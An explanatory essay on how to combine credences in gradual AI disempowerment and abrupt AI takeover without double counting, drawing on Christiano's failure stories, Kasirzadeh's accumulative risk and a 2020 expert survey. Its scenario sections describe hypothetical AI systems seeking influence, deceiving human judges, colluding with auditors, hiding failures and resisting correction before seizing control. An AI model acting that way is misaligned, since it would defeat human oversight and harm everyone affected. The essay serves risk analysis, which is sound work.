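# Double counting and partition problems in credences over gradual and sudden AI failure

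## Why probabilities of overlapping AI failures cannot simply be added

People who study the risks of advanced AI often give a single percentage for the chance that it ends in disaster. That percentage is a credence, which is a person's degree of belief in a proposition, expressed as a probability. Two people can disagree about it without either making an arithmetic error.

The event in question is usually an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002, and his definition, quoted in Alignment Forum's *Existential risk*, covers both outcomes. A future in which billions of people live comfortably but can never again influence civilisation's direction may therefore qualify.

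Most accounts of how AI could bring this about centre on abrupt takeover, in which AI systems seize control relatively suddenly and against human wishes. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) contrasts these with newer accounts of gradual disempowerment, in which AI replaces humans step by step and they lose influence over the economy, culture and states, without needing a coordinated seizure of power. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) drew a similar line between "decisive" and "accumulative" risks, and *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) developed the concept under its present name. CBS News presented it to a general audience in October 2026 in *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*.

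Suppose a reader already gives 20% to a catastrophe through AI takeover, then encounters a story of gradual AI failure, finds it plausible and gives it 30%. The probability of at least one of them could be anywhere from 30% to 50%, depending on how much the two sets of futures overlap. The reader has not yet estimated that overlap.

### Reasons for splitting a total

Nobody has to split a total at all. People do it because a bare 20% gives them little to work with.

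Probabilities of AI failures can help people decide what to work on. Kulveit and colleagues argue that gradual disempowerment calls for "substantially different" research and policy, including ways to protect human influence and to estimate how much of it people have lost. Someone deciding between that work and, say, tests for deceptive models wants to know how much risk each could remove. A future in which either effort alone would have averted the catastrophe belongs in both estimates. Adding the two estimates to get the total risk is double counting, because the total then includes the probability of that future more than once.

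Splitting an estimate into parts also helps people compare views, since two people who both say 20% may expect quite different things to go wrong, and only the breakdown shows this. Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), put the chance of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at more than 10%, and gave numbers for the steps of the argument partly so that others could disagree productively.

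Then there is checking. A person can estimate the pieces, add them up and see whether the result resembles the number they started with. This works if the pieces cannot coincide. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) contains a clean case, in which the probability of doom is the sum of two paths:

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Here p₁ is the chance that transformative AI arrives, and p₂ is the chance that it then takes over. The other two terms are the chance that the AI in charge is not aligned with human interests and the chance that it does not accept correction. The factor (1 − p₃) restricts the second path to futures in which the failure on the first path has not happened, so no future can lie on both paths and their probabilities can be added. People ordinarily use "gradual disempowerment" and "AI takeover" without any such restriction.

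### Partitions, coherence and "something else"

A partition divides the possibilities into cells that do not overlap and together cover every possibility, so exactly one cell will turn out true. Probabilities must sum to 100% only when they are assigned to the cells of a partition.

The standard theory of credence starts from such a set of possibilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes credences as coherent if they obey the rules of probability: none is below zero, the credence in the whole set of possibilities is 1, and the credence in "A or B" equals the credence in A plus the credence in B whenever A and B are incompatible. Scenario lists tend to misapply the last rule by adding credences in scenarios that can occur together.

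Someone who believes that the gradual and the abrupt catastrophe exclude each other, but gives them credences of 0.30 and 0.20 and gives 0.40 to "one or the other", can be led into bets that lose money whatever happens. Suppose this person treats each credence as a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if the proposition is true. A bookmaker sells them a ticket on each scenario, for a total of 50 cents, and buys from them a ticket on "one or the other" for 40 cents. If either scenario comes true, the person collects a dollar and pays out a dollar. If neither does, no ticket pays. In both cases, the person loses 10 cents. Some of these bets would be hard to settle, but the example concerns only whether the credences are consistent. Philosophers call this a Dutch book, and Bayesians traditionally treat exposure to one as a sign of incoherence.

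If the scenarios can overlap, the loss is no longer certain, because the person collects two dollars and pays out one in a future where both happen. Someone who gives 0.10 to both happening is right to give 0.40 to at least one happening. The same three numbers are therefore coherent only if the scenarios can come true together.

Exhaustiveness is a separate problem, because nobody can list every way AI might go wrong. Carlsmith notes that estimates built on the premises of *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* are lower bounds, because such catastrophes can also occur when some premise is false. A partition handles this with a catch-all cell, "something else", which holds the probability of all unlisted scenarios. Philosophers dispute what that probability should be. In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, de Canson (2024) collects several complaints that no figure has a principled basis,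 then argues that this is no reason to abandon catch-alls.

De Canson's example of how people come to consider new possibilities fits the reader of the CBS story well. Someone holding a wrapped book thinks it must be a novel or a collection of poems. They may then realise that it could be a paperback or a hardback, which cuts across both options, or that the poems could be in verse or prose, which subdivides one. Or they may hear of short stories for the first time, which are a rival to both. Gradual disempowerment could enter a person's thinking in any of these ways. It subdivides the cell "humans lose control to AI", but for someone whose old cell was "AI systems stage a coup", it may be a rival, or something that can happen with or without a coup.

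The effect on the total probability of catastrophe depends on which outcome a reader takes probability from. For example, they might start with 0.20 on takeover and 0.80 on no catastrophe, then decide to assign 0.10 to a purely gradual catastrophe without takeover.

- If the reader had been filing those futures under takeover all along, takeover drops to 0.10 and the total stays at 0.20. This is relabelling: moving probability from an old cell to a newly named one without changing the total risk.
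- If the reader had been filing them under "no catastrophe", the total rises to 0.30. The extra 0.10 is new probability mass, probability moved from "no catastrophe" to "catastrophe" because a pathway has been recognised.
- If the reader had not considered them at all, one proposal in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is to keep the old possibilities in their old ratio, here 1 to 4. They now share 0.90, which gives 0.18 for takeover and 0.72 for no catastrophe, and the total is 0.28.

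Philosophers dispute the ratio rule, but the example still shows that a new 10% cell can add ten points, eight or none, even when the scenarios do not overlap.

### The addition rule

For scenarios that can overlap, let G be the proposition that an existential catastrophe happens and gradual disempowerment is part of how it happens. Let S be the same with abrupt takeover in place of gradual disempowerment. Then

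P(G or S) = P(G) + P(S) − P(G and S)

A future with both features sits inside P(G) and again inside P(S). Subtracting P(G and S) removes the second copy.

Suppose P(G) = 0.30 and P(S) = 0.20, which are invented values. The probability of both failures cannot exceed the smaller value, so it lies between 0 and 0.20, and the probability of at least one lies between 0.30 and 0.50.

| If S happens, chance that G does too | P(G and S) | P(G or S) |
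|---|---|---|
| 100% (every takeover catastrophe is also a gradual one) | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 60% | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| 30% (G and S are independent) | 0.06 | 0.44 |
| 0% (they never coincide) | 0 | 0.50 |

Two separate estimates, however careful, do not determine which row applies. The person also has to estimate the overlap, and the easiest way is probably to use the left-hand column, the probability that a catastrophe involving a takeover would also involve gradual disempowerment. The total is then 0.30 plus the part of the 0.20 that lies outside the overlap.

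A total of 0.44 assumes that the two scenarios are independent, meaning that learning whether one occurred would tell you nothing about the other. There are reasons to doubt this in both directions. If the loss of human influence makes a takeover easier, the two occur together more often than independence implies, and the total falls below 0.44. Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*, gives a reason to expect less overlap. Today's AI agents are far more capable than they are reliable, which for now protects against acute takeover, but Skorburg worries about the rebuilding of human work needed to make them useful anyway. If the gap between capability and reliability lowers the risk of takeover and raises the risk of gradual loss of influence, the two occur together less often than independence implies, and the total rises towards 0.50.

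Overlap can matter even when both probabilities are low. If two independent scenarios have probabilities of 0.003 and 0.002, the probability that at least one occurs is 0.004994, almost the same as their sum, 0.005. But if one scenario contains the other, the probability is 0.003, and the sum overstates it by two thirds. Adding 0.30 and 0.20 in that case produces the same relative error.

A list of probabilities can sum to more than 100% without being a mistake. Someone who gives 0.70 to G and 0.60 to S is coherent, provided they also give at least 0.30 to both occurring.

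### Before, because of, or the same thing

Quite different situations can produce the same value for the overlap term. Here, "erosion" means the process of humans losing influence, whether or not it ends in catastrophe.

Erosion may precede a takeover that would have succeeded without it. For example, firms and ministries may have handed AI systems a good deal of work before those systems seize control. If people could still have reversed the erosion at that point, it was not part of the catastrophe, and the future counts only towards S. A high credence in erosion therefore does not imply a high credence in G. Jedlička thinks the gap between them is wide because people notice what is happening to them and organise against it, so a decline that looks steady in theory may branch or reverse.

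Erosion may also cause a takeover. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as a build-up of smaller disruptions that weakens society's resilience until a critical event triggers a catastrophe. Erosion is then a risk factor, meaning that it raises the probability of a catastrophe without being the catastrophe itself. Suppose erosion has a 50% chance of happening, and that takeover has a 30% chance with it and a 10% chance without it. The chance of takeover is 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.20. If the difference is causal, preventing erosion would halve that figure, which is a strong reason to work on it. But the 0.20 already includes the takeovers that erosion causes, so adding them again would count them twice. Someone who arrived at 20% without thinking about erosion may decide on reflection that it was too low,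 in which case they should raise the takeover estimate itself rather than add a separate probability for erosion.

A gradual failure and a sudden failure may also be the same event described in two ways. Suppose AI systems that already run most of the economy and much of the administration stop carrying out human instructions over a single summer. One observer might call this the last step of a long decline, and another might call it a coup. More facts about that summer would not settle the disagreement, because the observers are using different definitions. Apollo Research reports a similar spread in definitions of "loss of control" in *All Governances Papers*. Some are based on losing reliable oversight, others on having no clear path to regaining control, and some cover failures that already occur in current systems. When two estimates describe the same event, they overlap completely,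 so one must be left out of the sum.

### Pathways and outcomes

Some overlaps come from listing pathways, the ways a catastrophe can happen, alongside outcomes, the states of the world afterwards. Abrupt takeover is a pathway and extinction is an outcome, so adding "takeover, 20%" to "extinction, 10%" counts twice every takeover that kills everyone. Each pathway can also lead to several outcomes. Erosion might end with AI systems in charge, human extinction, or power concentration, where a small group of humans controls the future. Kulveit and colleagues treat power concentration as distinct from their main concern, in which power passes from humans to AI systems.

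Sorting a list by outcome alone does not guarantee a partition either. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, work with three outcomes: extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent loss of human influence. These overlap, since survivors of a collapse may also have lost their influence for good, so Sienicki and Sienicki define existential catastrophe as the event that at least one of them occurs. They then split it by asking whether some specified civilisation-scale disaster, C, happens along the way. Writing E for the existential outcome:

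P(E) = P(C) × P(E given C) + P(E and not C)

In an example with invented numbers, disaster C has a 25% chance of happening and a 60% chance of proving existential if it does, and there is a 10% chance that an existential outcome occurs without C. The total existential risk is then (0.25 × 0.60) + 0.10 = 0.25. The two terms can be added because C either happens or does not, even if the causes on the two sides influence each other. But this split does not measure the probability of the gradual pathway. Quiet disempowerment falls under "not C", while erosion that ends in a war or an infrastructure collapse falls under C, along with catastrophes that have no gradual element.

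Double counting can also arise from how a catastrophe is dated. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, discusses whether to define the term ex post, by what has actually been lost, or ex ante, by what has become improbable. If gradual erosion makes a later takeover all but certain, then on an ex ante definition the catastrophe may already have happened before the takeover. Sienicki and Sienicki take the ex post side, holding that a low estimated chance of survival is not itself extinction. On that view, the erosion is a risk factor until the takeover occurs. Either definition, used consistently, gives one catastrophe, but a person who applies the ex ante definition to the gradual scenario and the ex post definition to the abrupt one will count two.

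## Scenarios in which slow erosion ends in a sudden event

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, wrote *What failure looks like* (2019) because he doubted the usual picture of AI catastrophe, in which one malicious system takes its creators by surprise. The first half of the post describes a slow failure, and the second half, set in the same world, ends in a sudden collapse, though people often cite the post as the classic story of slow AI failure.

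Part I is about measurement. Machine learning searches over huge numbers of strategies and keeps those that score well, so it works best on goals that people can measure quickly. A police force can count reported crimes more easily than it can tell whether it has prevented crime. As AI systems get better at improving the number, it stops reflecting progress toward the goal. Complaints fall, for example, because the systems hide failures or pressure people who would have complained. For a while, people notice and choose better measures. Eventually choosing them becomes too complicated for human reasoning and passes to AI systems that pursue measurable goals of their own, and large reforms meet the combined resistance of millions of such systems. Countries that slow down fall behind economically and militarily. Meanwhile people do get richer, and well-informed observers can disagree about whether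 anything is wrong.

Christiano writes that there may be no discrete point at which a consensus recognises the failure. Later comparisons of takeover stories go further and claim that Part I has no discrete point at which the failure becomes irreversible. That doesn't follow from Christiano's claim, because a point of no return can pass without anyone noticing. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano placed something like a point of no return quite early, when people have delegated their work to a collective of AI systems much more powerful than humanity. Those systems could block any attempt to undo the delegation, and by then they would be doing most of what gets done in the world.

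According to Part II, training tries out many policies, or ways of behaving, and keeps those that perform well. A policy that aims to gain influence would also perform well, because systems that perform well are used more widely. Christiano does not know how often such policies would arise. Many different goals lead to influence-seeking, which suggests that they would be common. But training changes systems gradually, so a system might already be doing roughly the right thing before its influence-seeking became sophisticated enough to be useful.

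If influence-seeking systems become entrenched, they behave usefully at first. Their incentives change once society can no longer recover from many automated systems failing together. The collapse would probably come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems would fail, the disturbance would push others outside the conditions they were trained for, and those would fail too. Christiano also describes a bloodless version, in which military leaders issue an order and find that the institutions under them ignore it.

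### How the drift makes the break possible

Part I creates many of the conditions for Part II. Companies, governments, law enforcement and armies come to depend on AI systems, and without that dependence people could recover from a wave of failures. The defences also weaken, because once AI systems reason better than the people checking them, other AI systems have to do the checking, and those may have become influence-seeking through the same kind of training.

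Early failures are also hard to interpret. If an automated company takes its customers' money and disappears, it may have been exploiting a badly chosen measure of success, or it may have been pursuing a different goal all along. Christiano sees no clear distinction between the two. People who are good at repairing small failures may never see a medium-sized one that would alarm them.

A future in which the drift makes the break possible belongs to both G and S in the addition rule. Other futures belong to only one, since the drift could continue indefinitely without a break, and a break needs wide deployment of AI but not necessarily a long decline first. Christiano thinks that if AI progressed fast enough, the same basic problems could arise inside a single laboratory.

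The size of the overlap depends on how often the drift leads to a break. Christiano's replies to readers of *What failure looks like* (2019) suggest that it usually does, and soon. Carl Shulman, another writer on AI risk, complained that the post's language had misled readers, including a journalist at Vox, into picturing a future in which robot armies never seize control. Christiano agreed that a robot takeover follows Part I, perhaps about a year later, and that Part I was misleading about this. He had dwelt on the drift, though an onlooker might find it brief, because it was the last period in which people could still have changed the outcome.

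Shulman doubted that the intermediate state could last. He thought people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to build better-aligned AI and undo most of the manipulation, while people who could no longer do that would go on to lose nearly all control.

This exchange limits which pairs of credences make sense together. The reader in the earlier example gave 30% to a gradual catastrophe and 20% to one involving takeover. Suppose the reader accepts that 90% of gradual catastrophes also involve an abrupt takeover. Those futures alone have a probability of 27%, so the reader must either raise the takeover estimate or lower the gradual one. Subtracting the overlap would not be enough, because one of the estimates is wrong.

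Another reader, the researcher Wei Dai, proposed adding several scenarios to Christiano's story. In one, companies run by AI merge until a single AI controls a country's economy and turns on humanity. In another, the computing power for a rapid takeover already exists when researchers find the last piece of general AI. Christiano replied that both were risk factors that compounded the dangers he had described. Dai would therefore list them as two new scenarios, while Christiano would use them to adjust the probability of a scenario already on the list. Either approach can work, but doing both counts the same futures twice.

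### Capability, control and harm

Calling a scenario gradual doesn't specify what changes gradually. Comparisons of takeover stories often sort them by whether AI capabilities jump suddenly, whether one system takes over or many do, and what misaligned goals the systems pursue. In these comparisons, "speed" refers only to how fast capabilities grow. "Takeover" can also be defined broadly, as any future in which AI systems with goals that are undesirable by human standards make the most consequential decisions. Part I is a takeover under that definition, so anyone who uses the definition to estimate the probability of takeover has already counted Part I.

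"Flash economy", a scenario by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, can't be fully described by its speed alone. After a breakthrough, several AI systems become superintelligent within months and agree to divide up the Earth, each running much of one industry. In the first year, production explodes and many people get free housing and food. By the second, humans depend completely on the machine economy and can no longer shut down its factories by force. The systems then gradually use up farmland, drinking water and even oxygen, until humans cannot survive.

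In this scenario, AI capability jumps within months, humans lose control over a year or two while their lives are improving, and the fatal harm comes later and builds slowly. People may therefore call the same scenario sudden or gradual, depending on whether they are thinking of the breakthrough in capability or the harm to the water supply.

The same three clocks can time other well-known stories:

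- In the "brain in a box" story, one system rapidly becomes superintelligent in a world much like today's.
- Critch's "Production Web" is a slower relative of "Flash economy", in which systems that maximise output eventually consume what humans need.
- Christiano's "Another (outer) alignment failure story" follows systems that make the world look good to their human judges. People fix each deception they discover, for example when a factory colludes with its auditors, until the systems can control all the evidence that people see.
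- In "Soft takeoff leads to decisive strategic advantage", by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, many AI systems spread through the economy before one pulls ahead and defeats all opposition.

Most of these stories give no dates, so the table classifies them by the order and manner of events.

| Scenario | Growth of capability | Loss of control | Onset of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain in a box | Sudden jump | Sudden | Usually sudden |
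| Flash economy | Sudden jump | Over a year or two, during a boom | Slow depletion |
| Production Web | Gradual | Gradual | Slow depletion |
| Christiano's Part I | Gradual | Gradual, with no clear threshold | Gradual and disputed |
| Another (outer) alignment failure story | Gradual | Hidden by apparently successful repairs | Small accidents, then death or disempowerment for everyone |
| Christiano's Part II | Gradual | Sudden, after a long build-up | Sudden, except in the bloodless version |
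| Soft takeoff | Fast, but without a jump | Sudden, once one system pulls ahead | Not specified |

Five of the seven scenarios are slow according to the first column, and at least two of those five, Part II and soft takeoff, end suddenly according to the second. A person who switches columns between estimates can double count without noticing. Suppose someone gives 5% each to three mutually exclusive outcomes: Part I with no later break, Part II, and a brain in a box. Their total is 15%. Their estimate of the risk from slow AI progress should be 10%, for Part I and Part II, and their estimate of the risk of abrupt takeover should also be 10%, for Part II and the brain in a box. Both estimates are right, but they add up to 20% because each includes Part II.

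The clocks can also move independently because they depend on different things. In Part I, the measures that systems pursue capture much of what people care about, so the systems must become very capable before they could take control without the measures registering it. Systems that maximise only output don't face this obstacle, so they could take control at a lower level of capability. The influence-seekers of Part II only have to prevent humans from taking control back, not keep things looking good indefinitely. Two worlds with the same rate of AI progress could therefore pass the point of no return at quite different times.

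The slow phase may end well if people can easily fix misalignment by correcting each failure as it appears. But if the corrections only hide a deeper problem, they postpone the failure until the systems are more powerful. A competent response could then make the slow phase longer and the ending more abrupt, so a long quiet period is not necessarily evidence against a sudden catastrophe.

Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* estimates that risk and separates several ideas that people often group under "take-off", the transition from one level of AI capability to a much higher and riskier one. Take-off can be very fast and still continue earlier trends, with no project far ahead of the others and no AI system improving itself. Carlsmith did not assume any of the dramatic versions, and some readers inferred that the analysis excluded fast take-off.

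Carlsmith later corrected them in an online comment. He had meant the analysis to apply to fast and slow take-off, to one system or many, and to goals that go wrong either because developers trained for the wrong objective or because the system acquired a different one. It required only that misaligned systems end up seeking power and that this leads to existential catastrophe. Part of the discussion had specifically addressed people who thought there was nothing to fear without a "brain in a box".

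Carlsmith's estimate covers both fast and slow take-off, even though its premises leave out fast take-off. Someone who adopts his figure and then adds a separate probability for Part II is counting Part II twice. The probability of a gradual catastrophe in which no AI system seeks power could be added without double counting.

### Accumulated damage and its trigger

Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* distinguishes a "decisive" hypothesis, in which abrupt, large-scale events cause existential catastrophe, from an "accumulative" one, in which smaller disruptions build up and weaken society's resilience "until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse". The accumulative hypothesis therefore includes a potentially sudden event in its definition, so the two hypotheses do not correspond exactly to sudden and gradual failure.

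Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative hypothesis with a thought experiment set in 2040, the "perfect storm MISTER". MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity threats, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation and rights infringement. In the scenario, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Synthetic media have made rational public debate almost impossible. Attackers can turn networks of household devices against power grids and communications. Each problem makes the others harder to contain, but none has ended civilisation.

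Then an AI-driven cyberattack, which Kasirzadeh calls the tipping point, hits power grids on three continents at once. Billions of people lose electricity, weakened financial markets collapse, and years of disinformation obstruct attempts to restore order. Governments dealing with crises at home cannot coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

The perfect storm scenario ends abruptly on the harm clock. It resembles Part II in that a local shock hits a society that has become fragile, and the failures spread. But Part II leaves power with capable influence-seeking systems that people cannot remove, while the perfect storm could leave nobody in charge, so it is sudden without being a takeover. It also only partly involves AI replacing humans in positions of influence. A list with one line for gradual disempowerment and one for abrupt takeover may therefore miss it,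 and its probability would belong in the catch-all.

Kasirzadeh distinguishes the decisive and accumulative cases mainly by their causes. In the decisive case, one superintelligent system starts the disruption, reaches almost every part of society and grows stronger as it acquires resources. In the accumulative case, several AI systems do local damage, which spreads through particular sectors and combines. The distinction is somewhat useful for planning. Kasirzadeh recommends centralised oversight of advanced AI development for the first case and a network of bodies monitoring different sectors for the second. The distinction is less useful for adding up probabilities. Someone who lists "accumulated damage" and "a catastrophic AI cyberattack" separately has counted the perfect storm twice, since neither the damage nor the attack causes the collapse alone. Choosing one of them as the official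 cause would require a rule, like those mortality statisticians use for deaths with several causes.

Kasirzadeh cites the philosopher Toby Ord as a representative of the decisive view because Ord describes an existential catastrophe as "a single decisive event". But the collapse at the end of the perfect storm would also fit that description. Ord's phrase concerns the moment at which humanity fails, which could follow a decade of accumulated damage as easily as a week of machine self-improvement. Kasirzadeh's own comparison, a glass that shatters under increasing pressure, also involves a gradual build-up and a sudden break.

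Such a collapse might not be existential. Kasirzadeh responds to the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without humanity losing its future by arguing that today's world is far more interconnected, citing COVID-19 as an example. The pandemic is good evidence that a crisis can spread quickly, but weaker evidence that recovery would be impossible, since the world recovered from the disruption it caused. A person could therefore think the perfect storm is fairly likely but that it would probably not end in permanent ruin.

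### Resistance and sudden reversals

People could also cause the sudden event. In Christiano's Part I, populist movements push for reform but target it badly, and in the scenario by Kulveit and colleagues, an AI-enhanced security apparatus prevents revolution. Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that gradual scenarios, in particular those of Kulveit and colleagues and of Kasirzadeh, describe feedback that reinforces the decline and neglect feedback that would slow it.

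The argument relies on several social mechanisms. People act on what they believe is happening, so widespread fear of AI can change events whether or not it is justified. Those who lose work or status may organise against AI, while those whose income depends on it organise to defend it. Countries with different institutions will adopt it at different speeds. Close personal relationships with AI systems could also divide people, as some grow attached to the systems and others rebel against what feels like control.

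Jedlička calls one possible result a "social singularity", a break in social life that comes from people expecting a technological singularity, meaning a threshold in AI development. The social break could happen first, and if enough people acted on the expectation, they might prevent the technological threshold from ever arriving. They might also fail, and Jedlička notes that suppressing an uprising can strengthen the existing order and fix a society's path for decades.

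A gradual path could therefore turn suddenly towards safety or away from it, and Jedlička gives no probabilities for either. In the historical examples, English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the early 1830s, but the direct effects were often short-lived. Jedlička offers these cases only as aids to thought, though they do support the narrower claim that disruptive technology tends to provoke organised resistance.

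Whether resistance works depends largely on when it comes. A general strike could work while employers still need human labour, and an election could work while officials still control what the state does. Christiano fears that people will have delegated both kinds of power before enough of them object. In terms of the three clocks, Jedlička expects the approach of harm, or even the expectation of it, to provoke a response while people still have control, whereas Christiano expects prosperity to hide the loss of control until it is too late. A person's view on this disagreement should affect how much of their probability of erosion they carry over to catastrophe.

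Jedlička also allows that a gradual scenario might unfold for a long time before unrest interrupts it, and that AI systems might attempt a takeover in the meantime. A revolt could end the erosion, or it could create the period of instability in which Christiano's influence-seekers try to take over. So a reader who accepts that people will fight back has a reason to lower the probability of quiet, permanent disempowerment, but not necessarily that of a catastrophe that begins with erosion.

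### Active and passive loss of control

Public bodies and expert groups tend to use a different pair of terms, "passive" and "active" loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. In the passive form, people delegate important decisions to systems that are too opaque, complex or fast for meaningful oversight. In the active form, the systems behave in ways that undermine human control. The report adds that the terminology is not yet standard and treats "decisive" and "accumulative" as a related distinction.

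The distinction between active and passive loss of control is related to the one between sudden and gradual loss, but not identical to it. The influence-seeking systems in Part II actively undermine control, but they may look harmless for a long time. Passive loss can be quick if governments rush to hand over decisions during a crisis. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) lists active versus passive and accumulative versus decisive as separate dimensions. Even the accumulative kind has a trigger point, at which control is lost after vulnerabilities have built up.

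The boundary between active and passive also determines what an estimate of "loss of control" covers. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* limits its discussion of loss of control to active scenarios and covers passive ones partly in a discussion of human autonomy. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes both forms in one definition and adds that loss of control could come through AI systems gradually gaining economic, cultural and governmental influence.

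Someone who estimates loss of control under the Singapore definition and then adds gradual disempowerment counts the gradual futures twice. Under the narrower usage of "loss of control", much of that probability could be added without double counting, but not the probability of futures like Christiano's, in which passive delegation gives influence-seeking systems an opportunity to take control.

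## The 2020 expert survey that divided 100% among scenarios

One survey of AI safety researchers dealt with some of these overlaps by specifying in advance where the mixed futures belong. For *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), Clarke, Carlier and Schuett sent a questionnaire in August 2020 to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, 75 of whom replied. They asked each researcher to suppose that an existential catastrophe due to AI had occurred, and then to give a probability to each of five scenarios and to a catch-all, "other scenarios".

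Three of the five scenarios involve misaligned AI: "Superintelligence", a version of the "brain in a box" story, and the two parts of Christiano's *What failure looks like*. The other two are a war between humans that AI makes worse and intentional misuse of AI.

The survey's answers are now a historical record and have dated more than its design. Respondents gave them more than four years before Kulveit and colleagues gave gradual disempowerment its present name, and long before today's AI agents.

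### Where the survey puts erosion

The survey defines part 1 as humans permanently losing some influence over the future, "excluding cases where" Superintelligence or part 2 "also occur". Part 1 therefore includes only declines that never lead to a takeover. If a long decline ends with influence-seeking systems taking over, the survey counts the whole future under part 2.

Respondents gave part 1 about 18% on average. That figure measures erosion without takeover. As a measure of how often erosion plays any part in an AI catastrophe, it is only a floor, and the true figure could be much higher. Two imaginary respondents show how much the clause can hide:

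| Out of 100 AI catastrophes | Respondent A | Respondent B |
|---|---|---|
| Erosion, then takeover | 45 | 0 |
| Erosion, no takeover | 5 | 5 |
| Takeover, no erosion | 5 | 50 |
| War, misuse or other, no erosion | 45 | 45 |
| **Survey answer for part 1** | 5 | 5 |
| **Survey answer for Superintelligence and part 2 together** | 50 | 50 |
| **Catastrophes that involve erosion** | 50 | 5 |

A and B give identical survey answers, even though A thinks erosion is ten times as likely as B does. A's position is plausible. Anyone who shares Christiano's view that a takeover soon follows the drift would have to give part 1 a very low probability in this survey, however much the drift worried them.

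The real averages leave a similar gap. Superintelligence and part 2 each received about 16%. Erosion figures in 18% of AI catastrophes if none of those takeovers began with it, and in 50% if all of them did. Any erosion that led to a war or made misuse easier would add to either figure. Asking how likely it is that people had already lost much of their influence, supposing that AI systems had seized control, would have narrowed the range.

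The clause does make the probabilities of the three misaligned-AI scenarios easier to add. A respondent who followed it counted a mixture of erosion and takeover only once, so the sum of their three answers is a sensible estimate of how often misaligned AI is to blame. The median sum was 50%.

Other mixtures had no such rule. The descriptions explicitly rule out overlap for three of the ten pairs that the five scenarios form. Part 1 excludes cases of Superintelligence or part 2, and misuse excludes cases of war. The wording separates some of the other pairs fairly well. For example, Superintelligence involves one AI system and part 2 involves several, and a catastrophe counts as war only if deliberate human actions are its proximate cause. But a terrorist who knowingly releases a hostile superintelligence fits both Superintelligence and misuse. A government that uses AI to entrench itself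 while its officials lose track of what the systems are doing could fit both misuse and part 1.

Replying to comments soon after publication, the researchers acknowledged several limitations, especially in how far the scenarios excluded one another, and said readers should treat the results only as indications of what people find plausible. Clarke told another reader in 2023 that the scenarios overlapped. It is also hard to know how carefully respondents applied a rule that appeared in brackets at the end of a description. If some ignored it, part of the 18% is erosion that ended in takeover. The floor for erosion in general would still hold, but the figure for quiet erosion would be too high.

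### Medians, means and disagreement

The median answers were between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five named scenarios and 20% for "other". These six medians add up to at most 82.5%, which looks like a mistake in a survey that divided 100% among the scenarios.

Median answers can sum to less than 100% without any error, even when each respondent's answers sum to 100%. Suppose three people divide 100% among three scenarios, and each gives 80% to a different scenario and 10% to each of the other two. Every scenario then has a median of 10%, so the medians sum to 30%, while the means are 33.3% each and sum to 100%. A median doesn't depend on how far the high answers lie above it, and this survey had many high answers. For every scenario, at least one respondent gave 70% or more.

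The means were between 15% and 18% for the named scenarios and 25% for "other". They add up to slightly more than 100%, probably because Clarke and colleagues asked people not to estimate any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour. Someone who skipped war might still have divided the full 100% among the remaining options, while the mean for war included only people who estimated it.

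The same survey answers support different conclusions depending on whether they are summarized by median or mean. In *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, Martin adds up the medians and finds that war, misuse and "other" account for around 40% of the probability, which leaves most of it to the three misaligned-AI scenarios. Martin and Clarke's earlier breakdown used means and gave war, misuse and "other" a slight majority, at 51%.

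Neither average describes a typical respondent very well. The averages were similar across scenarios, but most individuals had definite favourites. Nearly all respondents (96%) gave 10% or less to at least one scenario, and 64% did so for at least three. The middle half of the answers for Superintelligence ran from 5% to 20%, and the average answer lay 13 percentage points from the mean. That distance would have been about 28 points if the respondents had split into six equal camps, each certain of a different option, so they were roughly halfway to complete polarisation.

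Respondents also had little confidence in their answers, with a median certainty rating of 2 on a scale from 0 (answers chosen at random) to 6 (as certain as one is about a fair die). Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, a blog post based on the unpublished full paper, adds that people tended to worry more about scenarios close to their own work. Policy researchers leaned towards war and misuse, and technical researchers towards failures of optimisation, by something like 15% to 10%.

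The correlations between respondents' ratings don't show how much the scenarios overlap. A reader asked whether people who rated one scenario highly also tended to rate another highly, and Clarke reported only weak correlations. But two scenarios could coincide in almost every catastrophe even if people's estimates for one didn't predict their estimates for the other. When answers have to sum to 100%, a high number for one scenario also leaves less for the rest, which pushes the correlations down whatever people believe about the world.

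### What people wrote under "other"

"Other scenarios" had the highest median and mean, and respondents could describe what they had in mind. Clarke and Martin read these descriptions while comparing stories of AI takeover, and found that at least a few respondents had explicitly described a variation on Superintelligence, part 1 or part 2. Some of the probability assigned to "Other scenarios" was therefore for variants of the named scenarios. Clarke and Martin estimated that the takeover stories they were comparing, together with such variants, covered between 50% and 75% of the probability, probably closer to 50%.

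Filing a future under "other" doesn't distort a respondent's own total, because it still counts once. But the 18% for part 1 may not cover all of the quiet gradual risk, since a respondent who imagined a slightly different slow decline may have put it under "other" instead.

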